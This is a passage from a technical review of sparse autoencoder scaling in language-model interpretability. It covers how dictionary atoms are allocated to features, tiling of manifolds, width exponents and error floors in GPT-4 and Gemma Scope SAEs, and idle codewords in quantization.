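With 131,072 atoms, a single atom again covered 93% to 98% of the words in each of the three groups. The dip also disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same limit on active atoms (k) as the largest ones, 128 instead of 32 or 64. This limit, which the allocation model leaves out, can therefore affect which features get their own atom.

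A further assumption is that training finds the best allocation. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran 200 fits on artificial data with co-occurring features, and none recovered the full dictionary. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest atom was only 0.5 to 0.7, and the codes were about ten times denser than the true ones. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which used data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, three kinds of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A TopK SAE did recover nearly all of them in one version of the data. That test had many active features, one for every five dimensions. An SAE can therefore miss features for reasons unrelated to allocation.

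### How many atoms each feature gets

Suppose that the loss on every feature follows the same power law, L(n) = n^(−β). One more atom for feature i then reduces the total loss by about βpᵢnᵢ^(−(1+β)). At the optimum this gain must be equal for all features that have atoms, since otherwise moving an atom from one to another would help. (The common value is the Lagrange multiplier of the problem.) It follows that

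nᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)).

If one feature is 100 times as common as another, it gets 46 times as many atoms when β = 0.2, but only 4.6 times as many when β = 2. When β is small, the loss on each feature falls slowly as it gets more atoms, so adding atoms to common features stays worthwhile for longer.

For codewords that tile a d-dimensional manifold, Zador's theory gives β = 2/d. Substituting this into Michaud and colleagues' exponent, 1/(1+β), gives d/(d+2). In Zador's theory, the density of codewords is proportional to the density of the data raised to this same power. Michaud and colleagues do not mention Zador.

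The exponents match because placing codewords is an allocation problem of this kind. We can divide the data space into small boxes of equal volume and treat each box as a feature. Box i contains a fraction pᵢ of the data, and nᵢ codewords inside it leave an error proportional to nᵢ^(−2/d). The same argument applies to flat pieces, where β = 4/d gives the exponent d/(d+4), which is also the power of the data density in the construction by Canas and colleagues.

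Putting the best allocation back into the total loss gives

N^(−β) · (Σ pᵢ^(1/(1+β)))^(1+β),

which is Zador's formula with a sum in place of the integral. The equal-share property carries over too: every atom accounts for the same part of the total loss, so a common feature with many atoms and a rare feature with few have the same loss per atom.

The number of atoms a feature gets depends on its size as well as its frequency. If the vectors of feature i have mean squared length vᵢ, its squared error has weight pᵢvᵢ instead of pᵢ, and nᵢ is proportional to (pᵢvᵢ)^(1/(1+β)). A feature three times as long as another gets the same number of atoms if it occurs one ninth as often. This weighting is exact only for the squared error, because an L1 penalty grows in proportion to length rather than its square.

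*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a framework for generating artificial test data, lets users set each feature's magnitude separately from its frequency. It notes that very frequent features dominate the reconstruction loss and very rare ones are hard to learn. When magnitudes are unequal, τ has to describe how the product pᵢvᵢ falls off when features are sorted by it. If magnitude is unrelated to frequency, τ stays the same. If rarer features tend to have larger magnitudes, the effective τ is smaller.

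### When extra atoms stop finding new features

If feature frequencies are proportional to i^(−(1+τ)), the best allocation is nᵢ = κi^(−γ) atoms for the feature of rank i, where γ = (1+τ)/(1+β) and κ depends on N. This number falls to one at some rank, and features beyond that rank get no atoms. We call the features before that rank "discovered".

If β is smaller than τ, then γ is greater than 1, and the sum of i^(−γ) stays finite however many features it includes. A fixed share of the atoms therefore goes to the most common feature, and κ grows in proportion to N. Setting κi^(−γ) equal to 1 gives the rank of the last discovered feature, so the number of discovered features grows only as

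N^((1+β)/(1+τ)).

The loss on these features falls as N^(−β). The loss from undiscovered features falls faster, as N^(−τ(1+β)/(1+τ)), so the total loss also falls as N^(−β). Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological because the share of atoms that represent distinct features tends to zero as N grows.

If τ is smaller than β, γ is less than 1, and the sum keeps growing as it includes more features. The number of discovered features is then proportional to N, and the total loss falls as N^(−τ), as it does for discrete features. The number of features per atom settles near (β−τ)/(1+β), or about one feature for every four atoms when τ = 0.5 and β = 1. The exact ratio depends on how much the first atom for a feature reduces the loss.

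If the density term in Zador's formula is finite, the whole dictionary follows the codebook law with exponent β. If it is infinite, rare features dominate the loss, much as distant inputs can dominate a codebook's error on heavy-tailed data.

The table shows the effect of making a large dictionary 100 times larger when τ = 0.5. The loss excludes any constant term that adding atoms cannot remove.

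| β | Manifold dimension d under pure tiling | Loss remaining | Growth in discovered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10% | 100-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 10% | 100-fold |
| 0.2 | 10 | 40% | 40-fold |
| 0.1 | 20 | 63% | 29-fold |
| 0.05 | 40 | 79% | 25-fold |

For β = 0.2, the most common feature takes about 22% of the atoms in a very large dictionary. The formula gives roughly 180,000 discovered features for 16 million atoms, or about one for every 90 atoms.

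Under pure tiling, the pathological regime begins when 2/d < τ, or equivalently d > 2/τ. For τ = 0.5, the boundary is at d = 4. If neighbouring atoms can interpolate, β is at least 4/d, so for the same τ the boundary moves to d = 8 or higher. At the boundary, the number of discovered features grows more slowly than N by a logarithmic factor.

Brill's own model lies exactly on the boundary. It uses percolation theory, the study of how randomly connected points form clusters, to derive τ = 1 and clusters of dimension 4. For a network that fits linear pieces, this gives β = 4/4 = 1. A network that fits constant pieces, as a codebook does, would have β = 1/2 and be in the pathological regime. These values describe a network's training data and may not carry over to its activations.

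### One manifold among many discrete features

Real features may have different loss curves, so Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which only the most common feature was a manifold, with loss n^(−β), and all the others were discrete. With τ set to 0.5 and β much smaller than τ, a dictionary of 100 million atoms learned only 3 million features. The other 97 million atoms tiled the manifold.

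This number follows from the same equal-gain argument. Relative to the manifold's frequency, adding an atom to a manifold that already has n atoms reduces the loss by βn^(−(1+β)), and giving the discrete feature of rank i its first atom reduces it by i^(−1.5). With 100 million atoms in total, setting these two gains equal gives about 3 million discovered features for β = 0.05 or 0.1, about 7 million for β = 0.2, 16 million for β = 0.3 and 61 million for β = 0.5. The problem is therefore severe only when β is well below τ.

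The result also depends on a very wide range of feature frequencies. The three-millionth feature in this simulation is about 5 billion times rarer than the manifold. Such a feature would probably never appear in the 500 million tokens that Bhalla and colleagues used for training, so the dictionary would not learn it even if it had spare atoms.

A small measured β can also exaggerate the danger. For hollow spheres, for instance, the measured exponent is about 0.05, but the true exponent could be 1/3 if most of the loss is constant. If adding atoms could remove only 15% of the loss that remains at 1,000 atoms, the gain from each further atom would shrink much faster than the measured slope suggests, and the dictionary in the simulated example would discover about 21 million features instead of 3 million. Estimates of β for this model should therefore subtract the constant part of the loss first.

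### Estimates of the frequency exponent

To estimate τ, Michaud and colleagues ranked the atoms of two SAEs by how often each was active. Both come from Gemma Scope, a collection Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Between the 100th and 10,000th atom, frequency fell with a slope of 0.74 in the SAE with about 16,000 atoms and 0.57 in the one with about 32,000.

If every atom corresponded to one feature, τ would be about 0.5 to 0.7 according to the paper, but this is inconsistent with the paper's definition of τ. A frequency proportional to i^(−(1+τ)) has a slope of 1 + τ, so these measurements would put τ between −0.43 and −0.26. A negative τ cannot hold over an unlimited list of features, because the average number of features per input would be infinite. But over the measured range, a negative τ would favour the benign regime for any positive β.

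Michaud and colleagues warn that atoms may not match features one to one. Absorption changes how often an atom is active, and so does using an atom to represent a combination of features. Tiling flattens the frequency curve because several atoms share the occurrences of one feature.

The allocation formula shows how strong this flattening can be. With τ = 0.5, β = 0.2 and 16,384 atoms, it gives about 800 discovered features. If one atom is active whenever a feature is present, the average slope between the 100th and the 10,000th atom is about 0.13, compared with 1.5 for one atom per feature. The Gemma Scope slopes lie between these values, so they could reflect either partial tiling of features with a steep frequency distribution or separate features with a flat one.

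Other estimates cover a wide range:

- Word frequencies in text fall roughly as 1/i, which is Zipf's law. If features behaved like words, τ would be about 0, and extra atoms would keep finding new features at any positive β.
- The loss of language models falls with their size with an exponent of 0.07 or 0.34, depending on the study. Michaud and colleagues suggest, as a "highly speculative" option, that τ might have the same value. Pure tiling would then be pathological above about 29 or 6 dimensions.
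- *Visual Words Meet BM25* (2026) counted how many images activated each atom of an image SAE. Over seven datasets, the slopes ranged from 1.20 to 2.32. Taken at face value, these give a τ of 0.20 to 1.32, and the boundary for tiling would be between 10 and 1.5 dimensions.

The image slopes, like those from Gemma Scope, describe atoms and not the underlying features, so τ is still too uncertain to tell which of the two regimes applies.

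### Signs of tiling in trained dictionaries

If many atoms tile a low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring atoms should point in nearly the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for this in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B by measuring the cosine similarity between each atom and its nearest neighbour. The similarities were higher than for random directions, but few were extremely high.

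In some of the SAEs, between 10 and 100 atoms had a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues examined one such SAE, with about 262,000 atoms, and found that every one of those neighbours was dead across more than 250 million tokens, so the pairs cannot be part of a working tiling. Many of the live atoms responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder whether training had begun to tile a manifold there and then killed one atom in each pair to reduce the sparsity penalty.

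By contrast, a meaningful fraction of the atoms in a 7,680-atom SAE for Inception-v1, an image classifier, had a very close neighbour. This could indicate tiling, but the neighbouring atoms might be duplicates, which an L1 penalty does little to discourage. If two identical atoms split a coefficient between them, neither the reconstruction nor the L1 norm changes.

Nearest-neighbour similarity is also a weak test for manifolds of higher dimension. On a circle, 24 evenly spaced atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with their nearest neighbours. On a six-dimensional sphere, 10,000 well-spaced atoms are about 29° apart, with a similarity of 0.88. The test could therefore miss thousands of atoms on the kind of manifold where the model predicts trouble.

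Bhalla and colleagues found a similar limitation in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of three manifolds (colours, days and temperature), they took the three atoms that best represented it, then compared several ways of grouping the atoms. Cosine similarity between atoms failed to separate the manifolds, while statistics on which atoms were active together did much better.

The tiling that Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama also weakens the case Michaud and colleagues made from the plateau near two atoms per dimension, because the Llama SAEs used many more atoms than such a plateau would allow. But a large number of atoms per manifold does not establish the pathological regime unless that number keeps growing with the dictionary.

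Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes on the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The crosscoders tiled the curve in much the same way at each size, and they conclude that the pathological behaviour does not occur in this setting. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the arrangement. Some splitting did occur, with three atoms covering the same range of about 20 to 45 characters but responding differently to the width of the line.

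A curve is also the feature least likely to take over a dictionary, because with d = 1, pure tiling gives β = 2, and a takeover requires τ greater than 2. The same threshold applies to the one-dimensional tilings that *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* found in Gemma 2 and Qwen3 models. These tilings appeared when a token alone determined the quantity. Tasks that combined information across positions gave higher-dimensional or incoherent representations.

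The width exponent, which describes how fast the error falls with N, offers another test of which regime applies. It is τ in the benign regime, where it depends on how common the features are, and β in the pathological regime, where it depends on their geometry. Zaher and colleagues found that the geometry of the activations predicted how the width exponent varied from layer to layer in two models, as one would expect if tiling set the exponent. But feature frequencies may also change between layers, in which case geometry could predict the exponent without causing it.

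Peng and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether larger dictionaries find new features, and their results point towards the benign regime. They checked whether features in a small SAE also appeared in every larger one. Of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 73% for the Gemini model and 69% for Nemotron had a match with cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 atoms.

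A finer tiling could also produce such matches, because each atom in the smaller SAE would have a new one nearby. Peng and colleagues therefore also used a stricter test, which compared when atoms were active. If a rare on–off feature split evenly into 32 parts, its correlation with any one part would be about 0.18. When a match required a correlation of at least 0.7, 60% of the Gemini features and 66% of the Nemotron features had one in every larger SAE.

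These shares are too high for the extreme case that Michaud and colleagues simulated. With τ = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the equal-gain formula assigns 58% of the 4,096 atoms to the single manifold, leaving at most 42% for features that could persist unchanged. A milder case of the pathological regime could still fit the data.

Peng and colleagues then compared SAEs with k-means. As the number of clusters grew, k-means clusters became smaller throughout, as a codebook's cells must. Larger SAEs kept a similar number of common features and added a longer tail of rare ones, even when k was fixed at 128 for every size. Arithmetic explains part of this difference, since the average k-means cluster contains 1/N of the data, while an SAE can have k atoms active on each input. But it does not explain why the more common features were also more likely to persist.

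Persistence was lower in larger dictionaries. In another Gemini SAE, 48% of the 32,768 atoms had matching directions in both larger SAEs. Random variation in training accounts for much of the shortfall, because a second SAE of the same size, trained with a different random seed, matched only 54% of the atoms. All of these measurements used embeddings of whole texts, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the predictions next on the residual stream of language models.

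## Reconstruction error measured in language models

The error of an SAE on language model activations falls slowly as its dictionary grows, and most published width exponents (s) lie between 0.1 and 0.4. Classical theory gives similar values. A close comparison is difficult because the measured exponent depends heavily on whether the fitted curve includes a floor, a constant error that adding more atoms does not appear to remove.

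### The scaling law for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues fitted the formula

error = A(k) N^(−s(k)) + B(k)

to TopK SAEs trained on GPT-4 activations from a layer five sixths of the way through the network. They measured the normalized error for between 32 and 512 active atoms, and trained each SAE until its error had almost stopped falling. Larger dictionaries took longer to reach that point, with the number of training tokens growing roughly as N^0.65. The 16-million-atom dictionary is not part of the series, because training it that far would have taken too much computation.

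With their constants, the three functions are

s(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 ln k

A(k) = 0.61 k^0.26

B(k) = 0.27 k^(−0.085).

The table shows what these give for a dictionary of 131,072 atoms.

| Active atoms (k) | Width exponent (s) | Power-law part of the error | Floor (B) | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.220 | 0.199 | 0.419 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.198 | 0.192 | 0.390 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.159 | 0.177 | 0.336 |
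| 512 | 0.28 | 0.115 | 0.157 | 0.272 |

At k = 50 and 131,072 atoms, the floor makes up half of the error. Doubling the dictionary removes 12% of the power-law part, or 6% of the total. Bringing the total to within 10% of the floor would take about 50 billion atoms, so the value of B is extrapolated far beyond the dictionaries in the fit.

Gao and colleagues also fitted the error of GPT-4 dictionaries against training compute instead of N. The best curve levelled off at 0.09, well below B(k) for every k they tested.

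The measured exponent rises by a factor of only 1.7 while k rises 16-fold. By comparison, a codebook's exponent does not depend on k, while the exponent in the lower bound for white Gaussian data is nearly proportional to k when k is small. At k = 32, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed more atoms to reach the same error, and their exponents were smaller. Activations with a higher intrinsic dimension would have this effect, but so would a longer list of rare features.

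Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor, because an arbitrarily large dictionary can reconstruct any input. They tentatively suggest that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, and that the error on less structured components falls more slowly. White noise is the extreme case, with a measured exponent of only 0.04. The error for such a mixture includes a term that falls so slowly that a constant describes it well over the range of the data, although there is no true floor.

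### Exponents at every layer of Gemma 2

The GPT-4 law describes one layer. Zaher and colleagues measured how the exponent changes from layer to layer, using all 844 residual-stream SAEs in Gemma Scope. These SAEs have JumpReLU encoders and cover every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers).

Most layers share only two dictionary sizes, about 16,000 and 65,000 atoms for the 2B model and 16,000 and 131,000 for the 9B model. Two sizes cannot determine both an exponent and a floor, so for the main analysis the researchers fitted a power law without a floor and estimated the exponent at k = 50. They could also fit a floor only for the three layers in each model that have up to seven sizes, from about 16,000 to a million atoms.

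They divided each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation, then averaged over tokens after dropping the highest and lowest 5%. Some such precaution is necessary, since *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports that at layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, fewer than one token in a thousand account for essentially all of an SAE's summed squared error. But a trimmed average is not the mean squared error of Zador's theorem, which counts rare inputs with large errors in full.

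Zaher and colleagues then described the geometry of each layer with four numbers, which they measured on different texts from those used for the error:

- Intrinsic dimension, estimated from the ratio of each activation's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. In high dimensions the two distances are almost equal.
- Multi-scale curvature. This compares an activation's 30 nearest neighbours with its 200 nearest, and measures how much more of the variance lies outside the local tangent directions in the larger group.
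- Tangent variation, the disagreement between the tangent directions at neighbouring points.
- Heterogeneity, the variation in estimated dimension within a neighbourhood.

The exponent starts high in the first layers, falls to its lowest around the middle of the network, and rises again to a peak about five sixths of the way through. Each of the four numbers predicts this profile well when one layer is left out at a time, but this test is easy because neighbouring layers are so similar. A harder test leaves out blocks of 6 to 11 consecutive layers, along with the layers next to each block. The table compares how well the best depth-only curve and the two main geometric measures do on this harder test. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative R² means the prediction is worse than always guessing the average.

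| Predictor | R², all 2B layers fitted | R², held-out 2B blocks | R², all 9B layers fitted | R², held-out 9B blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth (cubic curve) | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature together | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

Geometry has an advantage in this comparison because its predictors are measured on the held-out layers, whereas a function of depth has to extrapolate to them. That is a fair reason to think geometry carries information about individual layers. But after a flexible curve in depth was fitted to the smooth trend, geometry could not predict the small residuals, nor could depth predict the similarly small residuals from the geometric fit. The evidence is therefore mostly that two smooth profiles have matching shapes, in two models of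 the same family. The match is unlikely to be an accident, because shifting one profile relative to the other always worsened the alignment, and a formula fitted to one model explained at least 92% of the variance in the other model's exponents.

Unequal training is a more serious problem. The smallest dictionaries in the comparison were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with 32,000 to 524,000 atoms on 8 billion, and the largest on 16 billion. If the tokens needed grow with the number of atoms N as N^0.65, as they did for GPT-4 dictionaries, and 4 billion was enough for 16,000 atoms, then the 65,000-atom dictionaries had about 80% of the tokens they needed, the 131,000-atom ones about half, and the million-atom ones about a quarter. At the first two layers of the 9B model, the larger dictionary had a higher error than the smaller one at k = 50, which could not happen with full training because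 the extra atoms can stay unused.

Undertraining lowers the measured exponents. Zaher and colleagues argue that this does not affect the comparison between layers because every layer followed the same schedule, but that is only true if all layers learn at about the same speed. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that earlier layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge. Some of the link between geometry and the exponent could therefore be due to differences in how long layers with different geometry take to train.

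The Gemma exponents are also not directly comparable to GPT-4's exponent of 0.181, because the GPT-4 fit includes a floor and the Gemma fits do not. At five sixths of the depth, the Gemma exponents are within about 0.03 of 0.181. But if we ignore the floor and take the slope of the GPT-4 law between 16,384 and 65,536 atoms, it is only about 0.10, which is further from the Gemma values.

### Varying dimension and curvature separately

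Dimension and curvature rise and fall together across the layers of a real model, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial manifolds in which the two vary independently. Each starts as a flat cube with 4 to 16 dimensions inside a 128-dimensional space. They left 13 flat as controls and bent each of the others by adding 256 random cosine waves, whose amplitude sets the curvature.

The experiment used TopK SAEs with k = 32 and five dictionary sizes from 256 to 4,096 atoms. Every size had the same stopping rule, and each training step used fresh points, so unequal budgets or a shortage of data could not distort the comparison.

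The error fell below 0.00002 on the flat manifolds. Subspace capture predicts this, because 16 active atoms are enough to represent a flat 16-dimensional piece exactly. The analysis of the curved manifolds excludes dimensions up to six, because 32 atoms are enough in those cases to span the tangent directions and the directions in which the surface can bend to second order. A d-dimensional surface has at most d(d+1)/2 of these bending directions.

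In the remaining 113 cases, intrinsic dimension alone explained 82% of the variance in how fast the error fell with N, and curvature alone explained 9%. For the error at 4,096 atoms, curvature explained 51% of the variance and dimension explained 23%.

Zaher and colleagues use the error at 4,096 atoms as a stand-in for the floor, but do not equate it with the limit for infinitely many atoms. Their results may not involve a floor. For flat pieces, the error is proportional to κ²N^(−4/d), where κ is the curvature, so curvature should change the error at any given size but not the slope of the error curve on a log–log plot. Zaher and colleagues observe this pattern, apart from a small effect of curvature on the slope.

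A floor that rose with curvature would instead flatten the error curves of the more curved manifolds, so curvature would predict the rate. Zaher and colleagues use this flattening to explain why curvature best predicts the exponent in Gemma. But when they fitted the artificial manifolds in the same way, without a floor, curvature had almost no effect on the rate. The experiment supports the classical account of dimension, though it does not reproduce the role of curvature in the language models.

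### How the measured exponents compare with theory

At the six layers with the most dictionary sizes, the estimated intrinsic dimension d is between about 15 and 26. The classical exponents are 2/d for codewords and 4/d for flat pieces.

| | Width exponent (s) |
|---|---|
| Codewords, d = 26 to 15 | 0.08 to 0.13 |
| Flat pieces, d = 26 to 15 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Three Gemma 2 2B layers, fitted without a floor | 0.12 to 0.23 |
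| The same three layers, fitted with a floor | 0.38 to 0.40 |
| GPT-4 at k = 50, fitted with a floor | 0.18 |

The exponent changes with dimension in the direction that theory predicts. In the fits without a floor, layers with a higher dimension have a smaller exponent, and so do artificial manifolds with a higher dimension. Fits with a floor give weaker support because the three 2B layers have almost the same exponent, although in the 9B model the layer with the highest dimension still has the smallest exponent.

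The exponents do not agree. Without a floor, they are spread across the ranges for both codewords and flat pieces, so they cannot be used to tell the two apart. With a floor, they are too high for either. An exponent of 0.39 would require a dimension of about 5 for codewords or 10 for flat pieces.

Adding a floor raises the exponent so much because the power law then describes only the error above the floor. At the 2B layer where the exponent rises from 0.23 to 0.38, the drop in error between 16,000 and 65,000 atoms implies that the floor is a third of the error at 16,000 atoms. At the layer where the exponent rises from 0.12 to 0.40, the floor must be nearly two thirds of the error at 16,000 atoms.

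The classical values are unlikely to apply here, because the formulas hold in the high-resolution regime and these dictionaries are far from it. A million atoms provide only 2.5 per axis in 15 dimensions, and only 1.7 in 26 dimensions.

The dimension of the whole set of activations may also be the wrong number to use. Suppose each activation is the sum of points from five four-dimensional manifolds. The estimated dimension would be up to 20, and at 20 a codebook would have an exponent of 0.1. A sparse dictionary can cover each manifold separately, so its exponent would be at least 0.5, provided enough atoms can be active. Measured exponents would then be higher than 2/d or 4/d, as they appear to be in the fits with a floor. In the benign regime described by Michaud and colleagues, the intrinsic dimension would not determine the exponent.

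The estimate of dimension is uncertain because it depends on the scale of measurement. Shafran and colleagues gave each of their regions ten directions, which they call a conservative approximation to the local dimension.

### Does curvature leave an error that no dictionary can remove?

Any k atoms span a flat space, and the manifold bends away from it by an amount proportional to the curvature times the squared distance. In discussing the Gemma floors, Zaher and colleagues argue that this gap remains "even with infinite atoms" if k is too small to span the directions of bending. Their experiments do not test a claim this strong.

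For the best dictionary, however, the squared gap tends to zero as atoms are added. The distance in the argument is the size of the patch that one group of atoms has to cover. These patches shrink as the dictionary grows, so the squared gap falls as N^(−4/d), as it does for any approximation by flat pieces. The condition on k shows that one group of atoms cannot follow the surface over a patch of fixed size, but different inputs can use different groups.

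Even at k = 1, a large enough dictionary can make the reconstruction error arbitrarily small, because an atom with a free coefficient can reproduce any codeword and the error of the best codebook tends to zero as the codebook grows. This holds for all data with finite variance, whatever the curvature. The GPT-4 law, extended to k = 1, would have an error floor of 0.27, so it cannot hold for arbitrarily large dictionaries at that sparsity. Gao and colleagues make the same point about the k = 1 limit.

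A one-pass TopK encoder can also reach this limit. Suppose the atoms point densely in all directions, and the encoder's weights are the atoms divided by k. The k atoms with the largest inner products with the input x then point almost exactly along x, and each has a coefficient close to ‖x‖/k, so their weighted sum is close to x. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide TopK SAE with their initialization is optimal before training starts.

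A floor in the measured reconstruction error must therefore come from the encoder, the training, or an error term that falls too slowly to distinguish from a constant.

The encoder is a plausible source of an error floor in Gemma Scope. The flat boundary of a JumpReLU atom cannot isolate a small region in the interior of the data. These SAEs may therefore be unable to tile the interior with only a few active atoms, however large the dictionary is. This would be a true floor, but caused by the encoder rather than the dictionary.

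Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured part of the encoder's contribution. For Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 20 of the 9B model, with about 60 active atoms, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance by

0.186 + 2.708 N^(−0.317).

They then kept the atoms and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a search that chooses the same number of atoms for each input step by step. The fit became

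0.136 + 2.342 N^(−0.272).

Changing only the encoder thus removed more than a quarter of the fitted floor. According to these two curves, the search lowers the error by about 0.008 at 16,000 atoms and by 0.03 at a million. The encoder therefore adds more error as the dictionary grows, which flattens the measured curve. Gao and colleagues also found encoder error in a more limited test. They kept the chosen atoms and recomputed only their coefficients, which noticeably reduced the error, even for TopK SAEs.

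Gradient pursuit does not find the best code either, and it cannot repair atoms that the SAE learned badly. Such atoms were the main problem in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests on artificial data. As they increased the number of dimensions, the SAEs' performance levelled off far below that of methods that search separately for each input, even where theory guarantees exact recovery of the features. Training can therefore fail to find the best dictionary, although these tests do not show how much reconstruction error this causes.

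Short training has the same effect as a floor, because it raises the error most for the largest dictionaries. Those dictionaries also influence a fitted floor the most. Before fitting, Zaher and colleagues removed measurements that no formula of this kind can describe, such as an error that rises with N. This left 193 of 212 measurements, and most of the discarded ones came from the two largest dictionary sizes.

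### A slowly falling curve can look like a floor

Fitting the formula AN^(−s) + B to measured errors can give a positive floor B even when the true error tends to zero. Suppose the error were proportional to 1/log₂ N, as it is for a codebook on Brownian motion. At N = 2^14, 2^17 and 2^20, close to the smallest, middle and largest sizes in Gemma Scope, the error would be 1/14, 1/17 and 1/20, up to a constant factor. The formula passes exactly through these three points with s ≈ 0.17 and B = 1/34.

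The fitted floor is then 59% of the error at a million atoms, although the true floor is zero. At the four sizes in between, the two curves differ by less than 0.1%, so no realistic measurement could tell them apart. The true curve would not drop below the fitted floor until N reached 2^34, about 17 billion atoms.

Real measurements also leave it uncertain whether the error has a floor. The curve 4.32/log₂ N has no floor and only one adjustable constant, yet it stays within 2% of the first fit by Engels and colleagues at all seven dictionary sizes. Zaher and colleagues compared their formula with three alternatives, including a sum of two power laws, and the version with a floor scored best on a standard criterion at five of the six layers. The alternatives did not include a logarithmic curve. Their conclusion is more cautious than the claim about infinitely many atoms. They say that the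 residual grows with curvature and that extra atoms reduce it "only slowly over the widths we can train", which is compatible with classical theory.

### The nonlinear error

The total error at layer 20 falls from about 0.31 of the variance with 16,000 atoms to 0.22 with a million. Engels and colleagues split this error into two parts by fitting a linear function of the activation x to predict the error vector, x minus its reconstruction x̂. They fitted the function on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. They call the part it predicts the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. At this layer the nonlinear error was about 0.12 of the variance at every dictionary size, so almost all the improvement came from the linear error.

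A similar constant appeared at layer 12 of the 2B model. At the four other layers with many dictionary sizes, the nonlinear error seemed to fall somewhat as N grew, although the measurements there are sparser.

The better encoder reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, from 0.122 to 0.117. This error also seems to contain less that an SAE can learn. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part separately, the SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear error and 54% for the linear error, and the atoms trained on the nonlinear error were slightly harder to interpret. They suggest that the features the dictionary has not yet learned are mostly in the linear error. If so, and if the nonlinear error stays constant at any dictionary size, larger dictionaries alone cannot remove it.

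The classical exponents do not easily explain a constant error over this range. With 64 times as many atoms, the error on a 26-dimensional manifold would fall by 27% with codewords and by 47% with flat pieces. The error on white noise, which has a measured exponent of 0.04, would fall by 15%. For a codebook's error to fall by less than 5%, the manifold would need more than 160 dimensions.

But the nonlinear error may not be a fixed part of the activation. Since x is a linear function of itself, predicting x − x̂ linearly from x leaves the same remainder, apart from its sign, as predicting x̂ linearly from x. The nonlinear error therefore measures how far the SAE's output is from being a linear function of its input. It is zero for an SAE that always outputs the mean and also for a perfect SAE, so it has to rise and then fall between the two.

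A codebook makes this concrete. Suppose the data have variance 1 in total, spread equally over all directions, and so is the codebook's error, D. Because each codeword is the mean of its cell, the error is uncorrelated with the output. The best linear prediction of the error vector is then D times x, which accounts for D² of the variance and leaves a nonlinear error of

D − D² = D(1 − D).

The nonlinear part is 0.24 when D is 0.6, 0.25 when D is 0.5, and 0.24 when D is 0.4. Reducing D from 0.6 to 0.4 therefore removes a third of the error but leaves the nonlinear part almost unchanged, even though a large enough codebook would eventually remove both. As D falls from 0.31 to 0.22, the range at layer 20, the nonlinear part would fall from 0.21 to 0.17. The example therefore doesn't reproduce the measured constant, but it shows that the nonlinear part can stay nearly flat over some range of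 D without having a floor.

The split between linear and nonlinear error also depends on the training data. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope with SAEs trained on the 9B model's activations on clinical text alone. The specialized SAEs left a smaller error on such text, and a larger share of that error was nonlinear. The paper interprets this as a sign that a dictionary for general text leaves out many domain-specific directions, which a linear fit can still find in the error.

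At any given dictionary size, the error is also concentrated on particular tokens. Engels and colleagues could predict the squared length of the error vector from the activation with an R² of 0.7 to 0.95 at most layers. Adding atoms lowers the average error, but they found that the tokens a small SAE reconstructed poorly were usually reconstructed poorly by a large one too.

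## Unused and duplicated atoms

An optimal codebook of N codewords has no unused codewords if the data include at least N distinct points. Suppose one codeword has an empty cell. The other N − 1 cannot coincide with every data point, so some point x differs from its codeword c. Moving the unused codeword to x reduces the error there from ‖x − c‖² to zero. Every other point can keep its old codeword, so the total error falls, and the original codebook was not optimal.

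In a continuous distribution a single point has probability zero, so we split a whole cell instead. Divide an occupied cell into two parts with probabilities P₁ and P₂ and different means μ₁ and μ₂, and give the idle codeword to one of them. The error falls by

P₁P₂/(P₁ + P₂) · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖².

*A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) proves the result by splitting a cell in this way. It also shows that a codebook can use every codeword and still not be optimal. In the four-point example, Lloyd's algorithm stopped with both codewords in use and an error a third above the optimum.

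Dead codewords are therefore failures of optimization, not evidence that the codebook is too large. They increase the error less in higher dimensions. If 90% of the codewords are dead and the rest are optimally placed, the error is that of an optimal codebook a tenth the size. For large N, this multiplies the error by 10^(2/d), which is 10 for d = 2 but only 1.26 for d = 20.

### How codewords become idle

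Suppose the points −4, −3, 3 and 4 lie on a line, and three codewords start at −7, 0 and 7. The middle codeword is assigned the points −3 and 3, and the outer ones are assigned −4 and 4. The codewords then move to the means of their points, which are −4, 0 and 4. In the next round, −3 is closer to −4 than to 0, and 3 is closer to 4 than to 0, so the middle codeword has no points. The outer codewords settle at −3.5 and 3.5, with a mean squared error of 0.25. Moving the unused codeword to 4 and updating the means would halve the error.

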